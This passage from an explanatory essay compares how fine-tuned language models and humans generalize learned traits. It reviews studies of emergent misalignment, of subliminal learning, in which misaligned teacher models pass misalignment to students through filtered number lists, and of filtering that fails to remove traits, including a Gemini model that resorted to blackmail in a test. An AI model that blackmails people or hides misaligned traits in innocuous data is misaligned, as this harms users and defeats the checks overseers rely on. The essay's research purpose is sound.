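The judge adds more noise. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), two language models scored the same answers, and their rankings correlated at 0.60. If both judges make independent errors of similar size, a forecast that perfectly predicted the true quality of each answer would correlate at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.60) with either judge's scores. Averaging the two judges' scores would raise this maximum to about 0.87. It also helps to average scores over many answers per situation, and to repeat the fine-tuning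 with different random seeds to see how much the results change.

Suppose the developer's forecasts miss by 12 points on average, and chance accounts for about 5 points of error. Predicting no change would miss by 40, and predicting the average result of other models would miss by 9. The forecasts beat the prediction of no change, so they contain some information. But the detailed reasoning about danger and medicine has not improved on copying other models' results, so the developer should use those results instead.

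### When length looks like a change in values

Good and bad training answers often differ in ways that have nothing to do with values. Rao, Gong and colleagues found this while studying whether a model can recover from emergent misalignment (*An Emergent Mirage*, July 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, using the same questions each time.

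Training on risky advice made the model misaligned on eight unrelated questions, as earlier studies had found. Training on just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment. The second round of risky advice didn't bring it back, so the protection appeared to last.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team shortened them to a similar length, risky advice could make the model misaligned again after the safe training. According to the paper's abstract, the apparent rapid recovery also largely disappeared, although a caption still describes recovery soon after the lengths were matched. The safe training's protection, at least, seems to have depended partly on the answers' length, not only on their values.

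Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers suggested. They don't deny that it exists, and their own models became misaligned after narrow training. They used one base model and mainly one dataset, and they don't explain why longer answers had this effect. Their result is a stronger objection to claims about recovery than to Betley and colleagues' original finding.

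The medical example has the same weakness, because a refusal is usually much shorter than an answer. A model that learned only to be brief might give a two-sentence reply about rewiring a socket and leave out the dangerous details. A judge could score that reply as safe, and the developer would conclude that caution had spread from medicine to home repair.

To check this, the developer can fine-tune a control copy on the same medical requests, with the original model's answers cut to the length of the refusals. If the control also becomes "safer" about home repair, brevity explains at least part of the change. The developer can also write longer refusals, add short answers to the harmless examples, and compare replies of similar length in the test. The same checks apply to tone, formatting and stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", since any of these could distinguish the refusals from the other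 answers as reliably as danger does.

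## Where predictions from human learning go wrong

A developer can see the length of an answer in the training data, but models also pick up some traits from data that show no sign of them. Theories of human category learning give no reason to expect this. The comparison with people can also mislead because fine-tuned models miss inferences that people make easily, technical settings can change what a model learns, and some psychological models are flexible enough to fit almost any result after the fact.

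### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The student model that learned from number lists to answer Michael in German showed subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned another copy on the remaining lists. This second copy then chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

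Misalignment spread in the same way. The team made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write number lists, and removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. A student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. The misaligned teacher also wrote solutions to school maths problems, and the team kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

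A forecast based on the content of the examples would miss this, because a list of numbers is no more similar to owls than to eagles. Putting the same lists in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt did not change its preferences, so the model can't pick up the signal just by reading them.

Cloud and colleagues proved that any neural network can learn in this way if the student and teacher start with the same weights. The argument is short for a student that minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose that learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount t. The teacher's outputs then change by about Jt, where the matrix J describes how much each output depends on each weight. The student has the same J because it starts from the same weights, so one step of gradient descent changes its weights by

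s = η × Jᵀ × J × t

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the two changes together shows how far they point in the same direction:

s · t = η × |Jt|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to the teacher's change. This holds whatever the inputs are about. The proof covers one small step and doesn't establish how strong the trait will become.

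Psychology has no close equivalent of subliminal learning, perhaps because no two people start with identical brains. Cloud and colleagues found transfer between different language models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share their starting weights. But shared weights may not be strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models of 160 million parameters. When student and teacher started as the same model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

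### Hidden traits still follow similarity

The best reply is that similarity still matters, but between traits rather than between examples. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers that preferred a particular colour, animal or city. A teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In all 30 combinations of model, trait and data they tested, transfer was stronger within groups, such as shades of a similar hue, than between groups.

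Researchers can also partly predict which traits will pass from teacher to student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how an instruction to love an animal shifts a model's activations, then added that shift to the original model without the instruction. Across 16 animals, the more effectively the added shift made a Qwen model prefer an animal, the more often a student tended to pick up that preference (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, the added shift had no effect and the preference did not transfer at all.

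These predictions require access to the teacher, or at least knowledge of its instruction. A developer who has only the number lists cannot tell that they carry a preference for owls.

### When deleting the examples doesn't help

Deleting the training examples that show a trait can fail to remove it, although deletion should work if the trait comes from those examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) describes cases where this happened. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash had three unwanted traits: it sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed negative emotion when users kept telling it that it was wrong.

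The team fine-tuned Gemini's base model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, varying the source of the answers. The model still doubted the date and committed blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers. These traits disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's training data, which two models from other companies had written.

The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the ones from Olmo's data removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play.

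One explanation is that the remaining Gemini answers still encouraged the trait, through milder examples or the general character they implied. After deletion, the model would have generalized from those answers to the missing cases, whereas replacement would have given it contrasting examples. Negative emotion, however, hardly depended on who wrote the answers, but it fell when the team changed the prompts.

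Google DeepMind counts the result as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between unrelated models, but it was usually tiny, so it weakens that argument only a little.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had similar trouble with seven behaviours of an Olmo model they fine-tuned on about 25,000 examples. Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. The model kept telling users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like that phrase. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same behaviours. The main exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce and training on coding problems did not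 produce.

Filtering can work when a distinct set of examples teaches the trait, so the filters themselves were not the problem. When the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model then chose 6,000 examples to remove, nearly all of them risky, and the rate fell to zero. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of their seven behaviours already belonged to an assistant character the model had learned before fine-tuning, and that any assistant-like data would bring out that character.

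If so, this failure resembles human learning more than it first appears to. A child's shape bias also comes from earlier learning, and one new example is enough to bring it out. Before trying to filter out a trait, a developer can check whether the model already shows it when made to act as an assistant. Rosser and Lee did this by starting the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay,". For some behaviours, doing this and discarding unusable answers closed the whole gap between the two models.

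### The same lessons for people and models

Comparisons of people and language models usually use different materials for each, which makes any disagreement hard to interpret. In a 2025 study, *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland taught both the same facts. They made up a ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Learners judged statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and then saw the right answer. The two names in each pair always appeared in the same order.

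The test covered every pair in both orders. Someone who has learned that Lincoln is better than Einstein should also know that Einstein is worse than Lincoln. Other questions required combining several facts. The researchers used two kinds of ranking. One put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and the other put Presley higher.

| Ranking | People correct | Fine-tuned models correct |
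|---|---|---|
| Einstein above Presley | 90% | 79% |
| Presley above Einstein | 86% | 73% |

The models, three versions of Llama and DeepSeek with about 70 billion parameters, got every trained statement right. They did no better than chance when the names were in the opposite order. People remembered the trained statements slightly less well but generalized from them much better.

The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers excluded 18 of the 72 participants, who hadn't learned the original statements well enough. The models are also old by current standards. Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations influenced the models more than the people, but this is less convincing. The unexpected ranking lowered the models' scores by 5.8 points and people's by 4.6. Only the models' difference was statistically significant, but significance was easier to reach for the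 models because their scores varied less and there were many more of them.

The participants' strategies help explain their advantage. Those who said they had kept the whole ranking in mind scored about 10 points higher than the others. When the researchers put the ranking in Llama 3.1's prompt, the model answered almost perfectly, so it could use a ranking but had not built one during fine-tuning.

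Priorities among values have the same structure. A developer might train a model to put safety before honesty in some conversations and honesty before politeness in others. A person would probably infer that safety comes before politeness, but a fine-tuned model might not. Adding written-out conclusions to the training data, as Lampinen and colleagues did, could help too.

This failure does not count against every psychological theory, since Nosofsky's generalized context model cannot reverse a comparison either. The study gives a reason not to expect fine-tuning to produce human reasoning, but it does not test whether habits spread by similarity, and the misalignment experiments show that habits can spread widely.

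Traits also go together differently in people and models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* found that training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Correlations between human traits predicted the opposite, so a developer who expected a cooperative model to be considerate, because cooperative people usually are, would have been wrong.

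### Settings with no clear human counterpart

The optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights, can also affect what a model learns. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts a whole table of weights together so that the change is about equally strong in every direction it covers. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimizer affects which solution a network finds, as well as how quickly it finds one.

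*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the example of a small network with seven input sources and seven outputs. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, but the right answer depended only on the number. The network trained on 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. It learned those 14 perfectly with both plain gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon, but only with gradient descent did it also give the right answers for the other 35.

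The two networks resemble Reynolds's pigeons, but here we know what caused the difference. No optimizer is always better. In tests on images of digits, plain gradient descent relied on the digit's shape more than Muon did, but in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) it relied on shape less than Adam did. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that optimizers such as Adam did as well as simpler ones on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data in 10 of 12 tasks.

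Subliminal learning also depends on the optimizer and learning rate. Blank and colleagues found it with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, where a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal. Tang and colleagues found it with plain gradient descent, but only at a much higher learning rate.

LoRA's rank, which controls how many numbers each update can use, is another important setting. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on number lists from a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a much smaller model.

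The training method matters for ordinary traits too. In the propensity study, the side effects of supervised fine-tuning correlated at 0.71 with those of the same training on other models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning.

Developers who know these settings in advance can run small trials with the planned optimizer, rank and training method, then forecast from the results. Some settings also matter little. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found this for LoRA rank and weight decay, but not for the choice of trained layers. Both the trials and this finding rely on measurements of models, and research on people can't show which settings will matter.

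### Fitting the weights afterwards

Psychological models with free attention weights have a different weakness, because they can fit many possible results equally well. Suppose a developer finds that a trait keeps 70% of its strength when the topic changes and 50% when the task changes. The generalized context model can fit both figures exactly, but it could fit any other two figures below 100% just as well, so these results are no evidence for the model.

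The model makes a real prediction only when topic and task change together, and even then the prediction depends on whether the developer uses city-block or Euclidean distance. A developer who chooses the formula after the test can claim success with either result. The harmful sports summaries seemed to require giving each kind of training example its own strength. That makes the model even more flexible, just as the extra scatter did for Shepard's law.

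One way to make a risky prediction, meaning one that could easily turn out wrong, is to estimate a model's adjustable numbers from one experiment and use them unchanged in another. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*. In their first experiment, 207 people learned to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. A rule based on one feature gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The team trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of bugs. The table shows how many learners ended up following both the rule and its exceptions.

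| When the exceptions appeared | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually more often | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Equally often throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Gradually less often | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The researchers had chosen the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random mistakes to match people's average accuracy, so some of this agreement comes from that fitting. For the second experiment, they kept the same learning rate and noise and re-estimated only the rates of random mistakes.

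The theory was that introducing exceptions gradually helps learners unlearn an overly simple rule. It should help most after practice on another task that needs only one feature, because those learners have more to unlearn. Among 1,027 people, gradual introduction raised the share who learned both the rule and the exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature practice, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature practice. The networks showed the same pattern, with accuracy on the exceptions rising by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature practice and 1.8 points after two-feature practice.

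The prediction could have failed, so its success is better evidence than a close fit to the first experiment. But it was only about the direction of the effect. The networks benefited less than people overall, and in the first experiment they forgot part of the rule, which people did not.

In a comparable test for fine-tuning, researchers would estimate the weights for task and topic from one trait and use them, unchanged, to predict how another trait spreads. Kruschke's ALCOVE allows an even more demanding test because it derives the attention weights from the training examples, so before fine-tuning anything, researchers could predict how adding certain contrasts would change those weights. In both tests, the psychological model should also predict better than a simple curve with the same number of adjustable values.

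### An argument from shared regularities

Despite these failures, very different learners have a lot in common. Pigeons, honeybees and people all show generalization gradients. Rats and people both show blocking, and inoculation prompting in language models works much like blocking. Rats, like people, attend more to the dimension that a task requires. People learn simple rules before exceptions, and so did the networks that Rubruck and colleagues trained.

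These learners probably share the same habits because they all face the same problem. Shepard's derivation of the generalization gradient uses no facts about brains, and the Rescorla–Wagner equation, which makes cues compete, is itself a simple form of gradient descent.

On this view, a developer only has to show that language models learn from errors on examples that fit several lessons, not that they think like people. The argument can also account for subliminal learning, which is strongest when teacher and student start with identical weights, a condition that no animal meets.

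This is a good reason to expect gradients and competition between cues in fine-tuned models, but a much weaker reason to expect a particular cue to dominate. Dragutinović and colleagues trained two networks on the same problem with the same data. Neither made errors in training, yet only one generalized to new combinations. Pigeons and people also divide their attention differently on the same task. Forecasting how a trait will generalize requires predicting which dimension it will follow, and the structure of the problem often doesn't determine that.

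The shared regularities also come mostly from small problems with a few known dimensions. Rubruck's networks had three inputs and 32 internal units, and their only earlier learning was a short practice task. A language model has already learned many behaviours before fine-tuning, and the new examples may bring out one of these instead of teaching something new.

A regularity that comes from the problem alone should appear with any optimizer. But in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the closest parallel to Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons, the effect appeared with AdamW and never with plain gradient descent. A higher learning rate might have changed that, as it did for Tang and colleagues.
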